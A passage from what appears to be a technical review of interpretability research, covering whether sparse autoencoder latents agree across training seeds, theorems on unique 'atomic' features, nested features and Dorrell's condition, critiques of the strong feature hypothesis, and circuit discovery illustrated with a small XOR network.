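| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero. The ReLU SAE is much more stable than the TopK SAE with similar L0, but its reconstructions are worse. Matching sparsity, as Paulo and Belrose did, therefore doesn't control for reconstruction quality. The percentages in the table come from a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a partner.

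### Whether the unshared latents mean anything

Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to predict which of 200 passages would activate the latent. Its average accuracy was 72%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions from its description were 86.5% accurate. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. Evidently, an SAE from one training run can have a latent for a pattern that an SAE from another run lacks.

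A good description doesn't prove that the network uses the pattern, though. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, warn that high scores on these metrics do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered anything the network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions could still score highly, but the proportion of stable latents fell sharply. Agreement between seeds therefore reflects something the network learned in training, which the descriptions alone would not have revealed.

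In the trained GPT-2, the unstable latents were mostly narrow and had little influence. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned a "substring" more than three times as often. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The instability therefore matters less for summarizing what the model does on ordinary text than for finding shards, because a shard that acts only in rare situations would also have a small average effect.

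### Why the runs disagree

There may be one best dictionary that training fails to reach. Paulo and Belrose favoured this explanation in the first version of their paper, from 2025, and attributed the failure to the many local optima of the SAE's loss. A local optimum is a dictionary that no small change improves, even though a very different one would have a lower loss. If local optima are the cause, some runs should reach a lower loss than others, and the best runs should resemble one another.

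Several dictionaries could also be tied for best. Take the network with three colours and three shapes again, and suppose the dictionary has room for the six basic latents and one combination. If the nine combinations are equally common, the loss is the same whichever one the SAE adds. One seed may lead to "blue square" and another to "red circle", and better training would not make them agree. EleutherAI's post similarly suggested that different patterns of absorption can reach similar losses. The later paper expresses doubt that absorption is the main cause, partly because absorption gets worse with longer training while agreement between seeds improves.

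Finally, some features may not be directions. Paulo and Belrose mention research suggesting that networks have irreducibly nonlinear features, which different SAEs could approximate with different sets of directions. For example, a network might represent the time of year as a point on a circle. An SAE with three latents for it might place them at January, May and September, or at March, July and November, which cover the circle equally well. These two sets are 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.5, so the matching test would correctly show a disagreement. With six evenly spaced latents, two runs would be at most 30 degrees apart, a similarity of at least 0.87. All six latents would then pass the test as shared, even though each run's choice of months was arbitrary.

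The most useful evidence so far is Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones and span nearly the same subspace in different runs. The runs often seem to cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently, much as the identity matrix could be divided into pairs of pieces at different angles.

This happened in a test on a synthetic dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features each had their own direction, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but their latents for the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time.

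This favours ties or curved features over simple failures of training, but not decisively. The region in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, far more than a plane's two, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way. They also found that the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at around 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. We would expect this plateau from ties, but also from an SAE stuck in a local optimum.

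If agreement across many runs rose steadily as their final loss fell, that would point to local optima. If runs with equally low losses still disagreed, the next step would be to examine the activations in the region where they disagree, rather than the latents. Activations that bunch along a few separate directions would suggest a correct set of features that the SAEs had missed. A smooth curve would suggest a nonlinear feature, and an even spread would suggest that no set of directions is better than another. In the synthetic data, Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 hidden features by clustering examples in which a single unstable latent was active, so the activations still contained information that the SAE's objective had failed to extract.

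### Making SAEs identifiable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and the same latent strengths on each input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The definition includes the strengths because two SAEs could share a dictionary and still activate different latents on the same input. Suppose the dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, ½) and (½, 1), and an SAE may use two at a time. The point (3, 3) is three times the sum of the first two vectors, and also two times the sum of the last two. Both descriptions are exact and use only two latents.

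Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if they meet several conditions:

- Both SAEs reconstruct the activations accurately. This requires an encoder flexible enough to find the right latents, which the usual encoder, a single matrix followed by a cutoff, may not be.
- Latents that might be confused with one another are close to perpendicular. More precisely, take all the latents active on either of two typical inputs. For any strengths $z$ on those latents, $(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \leq \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \leq (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $\delta$ is small.
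- Latents occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths. In particular, for every latent there must be pairs of inputs that have that latent in common and no other.

(When they tried to check the proof by computer after the paper's acceptance, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak, and they replaced it.)

The requirement for varied combinations excludes hierarchies. If "is a comma" is active only when "is a punctuation mark" is, then any two inputs that share the first feature also share the second, which violates the requirement. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a dictionary that represents the hierarchy properly. A dictionary with absorption can satisfy the requirement, because its punctuation latent does not activate on commas.

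Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE in three ways. They allowed negative strengths, so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They added a penalty that pushes latents likely to be active together towards right angles. They also replaced the encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table shows the results as they added each change to the previous ones. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity of matched latents, and active overlap is the share of latents active in either run that are active in both.

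| Activations | SAE | Error | Dictionary similarity | Active overlap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic | Standard TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | All three changes | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia 160M | Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia 160M | Negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia 160M | With penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia 160M | With new encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

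On synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions, the changes took the method from nearly useless to nearly perfect. A correct solution existed, and the standard SAEs had differed across seeds because training failed to recover it. On Pythia, the version with the best reconstruction had dictionaries and sets of active latents that matched slightly less across seeds than the standard SAE's, although its activation strengths differed less. DINOv2, a vision model, showed the same trade-off between reconstruction and dictionary agreement.

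Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mainly optimisation. They may be right, but better reconstruction made dictionaries from different seeds more similar on synthetic data and did not do so on real activations. We would expect this difference if many different dictionaries can reconstruct real activations well.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so they use 32,000 fixed cluster centres of the data instead and train only the weights of the average. A relaxed version lets each direction differ slightly from the average. On DINOv2, this version raised the average similarity of matched latents across four runs from 0.54 to 0.93, while the variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

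This is a striking improvement, but part of it may come from runs sharing a starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each latent starts on its own cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start with identical decoders. The method may also not carry over to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get competitive reconstructions.

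### Stable and wrong

The easiest way to make SAEs agree is to train them from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped other researchers match latents between layers. Agreement that comes from a shared seed is not evidence about Gemma. A constraint on the dictionary can also produce agreement, by ruling out all the alternatives but one, and that agreement is informative only if there is some reason to think the network satisfies the constraint.

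In the dictionary with four directions, for example, once all the directions have length one, describing (3, 3) takes a total strength of 6 with the first pair and about 4.5 with the second. An L1 penalty therefore favours the second pair, while TopK favours neither. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs agree more. But the penalty depends only on the total strength, not on which pair the network uses.

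Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds can also agree on parts that the network does not have. Even if the network handles colour and shape separately, the best dictionary of nine latents has one latent for each coloured shape. If we leave out the bias, no other dictionary does as well, so every run that trains successfully will find this one and the seeds will agree perfectly.

Some methods in Fel and colleagues' comparison are stable but inaccurate. Convex NMF, an older technique that also builds its directions from the data, scored 0.93 for stability on DINOv2, the same as the archetypal SAE, but explained only 55% of the variance. Checking reconstruction can reveal this kind of failure, but not the problem with the nine coloured shapes, which reconstruct the activations perfectly.

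Tests with known answers are more informative. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, passed them through vision models, and checked whether each type of object got its own latent. The best latent for an object detected it with 94% to 96% accuracy in the relaxed archetypal SAEs and 81% to 83% in the TopK SAEs. This is a reason, independent of stability, to prefer the archetypal constraint. But they chose the objects and gave the SAE exactly as many latents as there were types, so the result shows that the method can recover a division chosen in advance.

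Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum", which seems right. A latent that appears under only one seed in twenty is a poor candidate for part of a shard. But a latent that appears under every seed isn't necessarily part of one either, because the nine coloured shapes would also appear under every seed. The same caution applies when Bushnaq and colleagues compare seeds for their decomposition of weights. To establish more than consistency across seeds, an analyst needs either an argument that the constraints match how the network works or a theorem that only one set of features is possible. Peng and colleagues try to supply such a theorem.

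## The theory that representations have unique atomic features

If a network's activations have only one correct set of features and SAEs can find it, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn the same features. Peng and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in October 2026. They call the features atomic and prove that, under certain conditions, no equally economical set can replace them. They attribute much of the disagreement between real SAEs to dictionaries with too few latents or too few latents active at once. Nelson and colleagues would class finding these atomic features as structural identifiability, which means recovering the concepts that generated the data and requires more than agreement between runs.

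### The postulate and the theorem

The theory starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions, and makes it exact. Let $f(x)$ be the network's activation vector for an input $x$. Peng and colleagues postulate $M$ directions of length one, the columns of a matrix $A$, and a list of strengths $z(x)$, none of them negative, such that for every input

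$$
f(x) = Az(x) = z_1(x)a_1 + z_2(x)a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)a_M,
$$

with at most $K$ of the strengths above zero.

$M$ may be much larger than the number of dimensions, in which case the vector might not determine the strengths. The postulate therefore includes a condition on the directions, the lower restricted isometry property:

$$
\lVert Av\rVert \geq \gamma\lVert v\rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries},
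$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose two lists of strengths, each with at most $K$ active features, gave the same vector. Their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries, and $A$ would send it to zero, so by the condition the difference must itself be zero. The toy network with three directions 120 degrees apart meets the condition for $K = 1$, with $\gamma$ about 0.71. It fails for $K = 2$, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out.

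Now take a rival dictionary $B$ with $m$ directions, at most $k$ of them active on any input. It meets the same kind of condition and also reproduces $f$ exactly. Peng and colleagues call the rival efficient if at least one of these holds:

- $m = M$ and $k = K$, so it matches the atomic dictionary in both respects.
- $k < K$, whatever its size.
- $m < M$ and $k < 2K$.

By their Theorem 1, if the strengths $z$ are "K-rich", every efficient rival is the atomic dictionary with its directions in a different order. Every exact dictionary therefore needs at least $K$ active directions on some input, and one with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ on some input. The theorem does not cover a rival that has at least $M$ directions and needs more than $K$ of them at once. Uniqueness depends on a preference for small, sparse dictionaries, much as 12 has a unique factorization only if the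 factors must be prime.

Richness is a condition on the inputs. For any set of $K$ features, the inputs on which no other feature is active can be plotted as points in a $K$-dimensional space, with the strength of each feature as a coordinate. The strengths are $K$-rich if, for every such set, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the points. For $K = 2$, this means the points don't all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. Every set of $K$ features must therefore be able to occur together, in infinitely many different proportions.

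### Why an efficient rival has to match

The proof is easiest to follow when $K = 2$ and the rival set has the same number of directions and also combines two at a time. When only features 1 and 2 are active, the input's vector lies in the plane spanned by $a_1$ and $a_2$. Each such vector is also a combination of two rival directions, and there are only finitely many pairs of these directions. If every pair's span met the plane in at most a line, finitely many lines would contain all the vectors, which contradicts richness. So some pair of rival directions must span the whole plane.

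The same argument gives a pair of the rival's directions that spans the plane of $a_1$ and $a_3$. This plane meets the previous one in the line through $a_1$. The isometry condition ensures that the rival's two pairs share exactly one direction, $b_j$, which must lie on that line. Both directions have length one and neither dictionary uses negative strengths, so $a_1 = b_j$. Repeating this for every feature shows that the two dictionaries contain the same directions.

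A rival can't have $k < K$, since $k$ directions would then be too few to span a $K$-dimensional space. The harder case is a smaller rival with $k < 2K$. Peng and colleagues link each $a_i$ to the rival directions needed to write it. Any group of up to $2K$ atoms then has links to at least as many rival directions as it has atoms, and any group of up to $K$ atoms has links to at most $2K - 1$. They prove from these two facts that every atom can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival can't be smaller. They proved restricted versions of the theorems themselves, used AI to prove the final general versions, and have published verifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

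Richness is an idealisation because it requires infinitely many inputs, and a model that reads texts of limited length has only finitely many. The proof would still work with finitely many inputs if there were more suitably varied ones than the rival's sets of active directions could cover. But a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 128 active has about $10^{439}$ such sets, so nobody could confirm richness by collecting text.

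### Coloured shapes and the need for variety

Theorem 1 does not apply to the network with three colours and three shapes, because its six features are not rich. Their directions satisfy the postulate with $M = 6$ and $K = 2$, but a dictionary of nine coloured shapes also reproduces every input, with one active latent. Richness fails because blue and square are each either off or on at strength 1, so whenever both are on, the point is (1, 1), and all such points lie on one line. Richness also requires inputs whose two features are blue and red, and there are none.

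The theorem does apply to these inputs if we take the nine coloured shapes as the atoms. The inputs then satisfy the postulate with $M = 9$ and $K = 1$, and they are rich, because for $K = 1$ each feature only has to be active alone on some input. The unique efficient dictionary is then the one that does not separate colour from shape. The six-latent dictionary is smaller, but it is inefficient because it uses two latents at a time.

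Suppose instead that colours and shapes vary in strength independently, so that some inputs are strongly blue and only faintly square. The vectors for blue squares now fill part of a plane, and a single latent covers only one line in it. The plane for blue squares and the plane for blue circles meet in the direction for blue, so any exact dictionary that meets the isometry condition and uses two latents at a time must contain that direction. The same argument applies to the other five directions. It holds without full richness, since two colours still never occur together.

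Uniqueness therefore depends on how varied the inputs are. The same six directions are the only efficient answer for one set of inputs but not for another, even though the network might process colour and shape with separate weights in both cases. It is unclear how often real features vary enough. For example, a token either is a comma or isn't, and if the network represents every comma at the same strength, the feature lacks the variation that the proof relies on.

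### Dictionaries that are too small

A trained SAE reconstructs imperfectly, sees only its training data and probably has far fewer latents than $M$. For this situation Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the proportion of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the total of these proportions for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary of $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ whenever

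$$
p_i \geq C\,T(m),
$$

where the constant $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. To recover an atom, the dictionary must have a latent that points in nearly the same direction and, with a suitable threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover a growing list of atoms that starts with the most common.

This result replaces the richness assumption with assumptions about probabilities. It assumes that every input has exactly $K$ active atoms, that no atom's presence guarantees another's, and that the strengths vary smoothly over the whole range from 0 to 1. The dictionary must also use the true $K$ and have an error within a constant factor of the best possible. Peng and colleagues compare the result to choosing a small vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent a single word for the pair, but that word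 is awkward for describing a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are useful in more situations, so they stay in the vocabulary as it grows.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, a dictionary of size $m$ is guaranteed to recover only about the $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ most common atoms. For $\alpha = 2$, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the guarantee covers no atoms until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set. SAEs trained on simulated data recovered a much larger share, which suggests that a better bound is possible.

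### Parents and children

Hierarchies break one of these assumptions, since "is a punctuation mark" is never absent when "is a comma" is active. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children, in which every active family contributes its parent and exactly one child. A large enough dictionary has latents that fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each of the children. Their directions are not unique, however. For a parent $i$, a child $j$ and any $\lambda \geq 0$,

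$$
z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).
$$

Both sides describe the same vector with the same active features. If the parent and child are perpendicular and $\lambda = 2$, the child's new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to its old one. So even if each latent in one SAE fires on exactly the same inputs as its counterpart in another, the two may point in different directions.

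This theorem seems to conflict with Dorrell's result that no optimal dictionary keeps a general latent alongside a specific one that depends on it, but the two results use different losses. Dorrell analyses an L1 penalty, which favours merging a parent and child for the same reason that it favours a single latent for blue squares. Suppose a perpendicular parent and child are both active at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the child's direction tilts towards the parent's until the parent's latent has fallen to strength ½, the total drops to about 1.62. Each small tilt along the way lowers the loss, so the separate latents are unstable.

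Peng and colleagues instead cap the number of active latents at the true $K$ and don't penalize their strength, which removes this incentive. They also assume that the strengths of the parent and child vary separately, so one merged direction can't reproduce every combination. If the comma and punctuation features always had strength 1 when active, the merged latent would reconstruct them perfectly, and training a TopK SAE wouldn't favor separate latents.

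Dorrell's condition applies to any pair of latents. Suppose we subtract the mean from the first latent's activations and rescale them so that "off" becomes −1. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two latents, $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values the first latent takes while the second is off. If the first latent is for labradors and the second is for dogs, the first is always off when the second is off. The range then contains only −1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. Two unrelated latents usually satisfy the condition easily.

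On the text used to train it, an SAE for GPT-2 Small had no violations of Dorrell's condition among about 14 million pairs of latents, but it had violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent fired occasionally on French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fired widely, including whenever a latent for "as" or "like" fired, so the two latents became parent and child. Dorrell's condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. Violations are more informative than a pass, because they show that a dictionary suited to one body of text can be unsuited to another even though the network is the same. The recovery principle allows different atoms to be common in different texts, but an analyst can't tell from one dataset which features are nested in all texts.

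### Matching latents across sizes and datasets

If the theory is true, many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and large SAEs should have latents for both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector: Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on embeddings of about 90 million texts. The number of active latents, $k$, rose with size from 32 to 128.

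To compare two SAEs, they matched as many latents as possible one-to-one between them, allowing a match only if the latents' decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A latent counted as persistent if it had a match in each of the larger SAEs. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. When the test used the correlation between activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

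The table shows how the result depends on size, $k$ and seed. For the $k = 128$ columns, Peng and colleagues retrained only the smaller SAE and compared it with the same larger SAEs as before. The last column compares two Gemini SAEs with the same size and original $k$ but different seeds.

| Latents | Original $k$ | Gemini persistent | Gemini, $k = 128$ | Nemotron persistent | Nemotron, $k = 128$ | Gemini, matched across seeds |
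|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

These results are strong evidence against the view that every latent keeps splitting as the dictionary grows. If every latent did, few latents from an SAE with 4,096 latents would persist in one 32 times as large. For the larger source dictionaries, more common latents were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts, but the association was weaker for the smallest ones.

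The matching rule is fairly generous, though. It uses only decoder directions and makes each comparison separately. At a threshold of 0.7, one latent's matches in two larger SAEs could be more than 90 degrees apart. "Persistent" therefore means that each larger SAE has something similar, which is weaker than finding the same latent in all of them. The seed figures also explain part of the disagreement at the largest size in the table. Nearly half of the 32,768 latents fail to match when only the seed changes, so the theory has to explain why training misses so many atoms even with the data and size held fixed. (The agreement is still higher than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for larger SAEs on Llama, but their test was stricter.)

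To compare results across texts, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection of datasets and on four subsets. Two subsets came from separating the Wikipedia-based datasets from the others, and two from dividing the datasets at random. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of SAEs. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and for most pairs of datasets almost none did.

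PCA is an easy baseline to beat because small changes in the dataset can rotate its components when the data vary almost equally along two directions. If the variances were exactly equal, as with an identity covariance matrix, any rotation of the components would fit equally well. A method that groups texts by topic without assuming atoms would be a harder baseline to beat, since the datasets probably share many topics.

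### Parents that vanish and return

To test hierarchies, Peng and colleagues used categories with known parents: the first one or two letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of about 69,000 cities, and the biological classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, they used half of the data to choose the latent and threshold that detected it best, then tested that choice on the other half. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the category that it detects. Average scores were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of every hierarchy.

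Some parent latents disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and came back in larger ones. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best "a" latent fired on 24% of the "ab" words, and a separate latent fired on most of them. With 131,072 latents, the best "a" latent fired on 95%.

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. Suppose the atoms are pet, dog and cat, and every pet is a dog or a cat. A dictionary with one latent learns roughly "pet". A dictionary with two learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on all pets. A dictionary with three can learn a separate latent for each atom. On this account, latents like the one for Albert Einstein that Leask and colleagues decomposed would be molecules. A large enough dictionary with enough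 active latents should replace them with atoms.

But $k$, the number of latents an SAE can use at a time, matters at least as much as size. It was 32 for the SAEs with 512 and 2,048 latents and 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs $k = 128$, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This result supports the idea of molecules, which need fewer active latents, but weakens the evidence that parents return because the dictionary has grown.

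It also leaves the analyst to choose $k$. The recovery principle assumes the true $K$, which nobody knows for a real network. Simulations suggest that the choice needn't be exact, and Peng and colleagues point to earlier work that tunes sparsity by looking for latents at right angles to each other. In their own SAEs, the typical similarity between latents for different prefixes fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, though $k$ also doubled. Choosing $k$ by looking for right angles makes sense if atoms are nearly perpendicular, but the postulate doesn't require that, so this method adds another assumption about the features.

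The hierarchy scores also need a random baseline. A larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, which could improve the best score even if training had found no atoms. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines were competitive with a fully trained BatchTopK SAE on four common measures. The match between latents and human categories is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than the persistence of latents across dictionary sizes, which doesn't depend on labels.

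### The latents without matches

About 30% of the latents in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, and over half of those in the SAEs with 32,768, have no match in at least one larger SAE. The theory can describe these as molecules, or as rare atoms that a given run happened to find, but it doesn't predict how many there should be. Because the constant $C$ and the frequency of each atom are unknown, a persistence of 40% would have fitted the theory about as well as 70%. Finding almost no matches would have counted heavily against the theory, so the results do test it, though imprecisely.

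The evidence also fits a mixed picture, in which some features have their own directions and reappear in every run, while others lie in regions that no single set of directions divides best, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic dataset. Peng and colleagues address the related worry that some features are curves and surfaces by showing that small sets of their latents can reproduce the curved arrangement of dates and colours. Atoms can therefore account for such shapes, but each curve might equally be one feature that the SAE has split into several latents.

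The choice of models also matters, because the evidence for atoms so far comes from embeddings. An embedding is its model's final output, trained to summarise a text for search and comparison, and no later layer computes with it. By contrast, a policy's internal activations also carry intermediate results that the policy uses to choose an action. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory.

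They also compared the two embedding models with each other. The largest SAEs had 131,072 latents each, and about 11,000 of these matched across the models when a match required a correlation of 0.7 between activations. These matches may mean that different networks share one set of atoms. They could also reflect the topics in the text, which was the same for both models, in which case they would be weak evidence about how either network works.

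### Whether directions are the whole story

The postulate requires the atoms to sum to $f(x)$ exactly for every input. Lewis Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind when he wrote *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). In the essay, he accepts that networks represent many properties as directions but doubts that everything in a network works this way. In a later review of the essay, he said he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong.

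Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts, since "dog" can be a single concept or a collection of breeds. He also points out that a network may need internal variables, such as a counter for a repeated step, that match no property of the input. Neither of these arguments about meaning counts against the theorem, because an atom doesn't have to mean anything to a person. He thinks a theory of atoms is more defensible if it leaves their meaning open, though he remains sceptical of it. The tests would miss a counter, however, because an analyst could never find it using labels for texts.

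Smith's more serious argument is about knowledge that a system uses but does not represent explicitly. He calls this tacit representation, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The choice is explicit, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith argues that a system can likewise pursue a goal through many separate habits without representing the goal anywhere. If he is right, a complete list of the atoms in a policy could omit something that strongly influences its decisions.

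The postulate could still hold, because every vector in such a system might be a sparse sum of atoms, but this limits what the atoms can explain. In the discussion of his essay, Smith also observed that strong versions of the hypothesis imply a set of true features on which a large enough or well-tuned SAE should converge. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues have since found some evidence, at least for common latents in embedding models, but they have not found an SAE size at which the list of features is complete.

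### From features to mechanisms

Even a complete and unique list of features would not determine the network's mechanisms. Smith gives the example of a feature for Arabic text. The network might compute it from the alphabet alone or from grammar as well. These are different computations, even if they give the feature the same strength on every input the analyst has tried. StefanHex, in the forum comment *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* (2024), accordingly asks for features that are a property of the model's weights and that a researcher could recognise without the full dataset. Peng and colleagues define atoms in terms of the network's activations over all possible inputs, without reference to the weights that produce or use them.

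Even when the computation is fully known, unique features can leave more than one way to divide it into mechanisms. Suppose a policy has unique features for "Anna is nearby" and "Ben is nearby" in one layer and for "visit" in the next, and that either of the first two can activate the third. An analyst could describe this as one mechanism for visiting friends or as two mechanisms, one for each friend. Both descriptions use the same three features but group the connections between them differently.

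## Several circuits for one behaviour

In circuit discovery, a researcher looks for the connections directly by picking one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and searching for the part of the network that produces it. Researchers who repeat such searches usually find different circuits. If every sound search for the circuit behind "visit a friend" found the same one, an analyst could see whether Anna and Ben activate one mechanism or two.

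### How researchers find and score circuits

The researcher first chooses the units. In a small network these are usually neurons and the weights that connect them. In a language model they are usually feedforward blocks and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. An edge between two of these means that one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. The researcher then ablates everything outside a candidate circuit, runs what is left on examples of the behaviour, and compares its outputs with the full network's. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define the circuit error as the share of inputs on which the two differ:

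$$
\text{error}(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)],
$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $S$ is the circuit, $g$ is the full network, and the term in the sum is 1 when their outputs match and 0 when they don't. For language models, researchers often compare the probabilities of every possible next token instead. They also check that the circuit is small and that the network fails without it.

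A language model has too many edges to test every subset. A method called ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. Other methods estimate each edge's importance from gradients, or train a mask that switches edges on and off.

The result also depends on whether researchers replace the ablated activations with zero, an average, or values from another input, which is called resampling. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because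 they hardly varied between questions. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city, so zero ablation would include them in the circuit and resampling would leave them out.

Where a behaviour happens is a separate question from what algorithm the circuit runs. Some researchers find a circuit, then interpret its parts. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its steps. They test a match with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input, save the activations that supposedly hold a step's value, and insert them while the network runs on a second input. If the match is right, the network's output should equal the algorithm's output on the second input with that one step's value taken from the first. Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which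 the two outputs agree.

### A small network with a spare unit

Consider a network with two inputs, $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 when exactly one of them is on. This is the XOR function. The network has three hidden units, and two of them are identical:

$$
s = \text{ReLU}(A+B), \qquad t_1 = t_2 = \text{ReLU}(A+B-1), \qquad y = s - 2t_1 - 2t_2.
$$

Its output is 1 if $y$ is above ½ and 0 otherwise.

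| Inputs | $s$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | $y$ | $y$ without $t_2$ | $y$ without $t_1$ and $t_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The outputs are still correct without $t_2$ and, by symmetry, without $t_1$. Without both, the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. Three circuits therefore have zero error: $s$ with $t_1$, $s$ with $t_2$, and all three units. Asking for the smallest circuit eliminates only the three-unit circuit. Removing one unit at a time is also misleading, because it suggests that neither $t_1$ nor $t_2$ matters.

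In the circuit of $s$ and $t_1$, $t_1$ computes "both", since it is positive only when both inputs are on. But $s$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so an analyst who wants a true-or-false label has to choose a cutoff. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes $s$ mean "at least one", and a cutoff between 1 and 2 makes it mean "both". The second reading fails because $s$ and $t_1$ would both be labelled false whether no inputs or one input is on, although the circuit's output differs between those two cases.

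Even with the first reading, the last step could compute either "$s$ and not $t_1$" or "exactly one of $s$ and $t_1$". These differ only when $s$ is false and $t_1$ is true. No input produces that combination, but an interchange intervention can. If we run the circuit with both inputs on but insert the value of $s$ from a run with both off, $y$ is −2 and the output is 0. This matches only "$s$ and not $t_1$".

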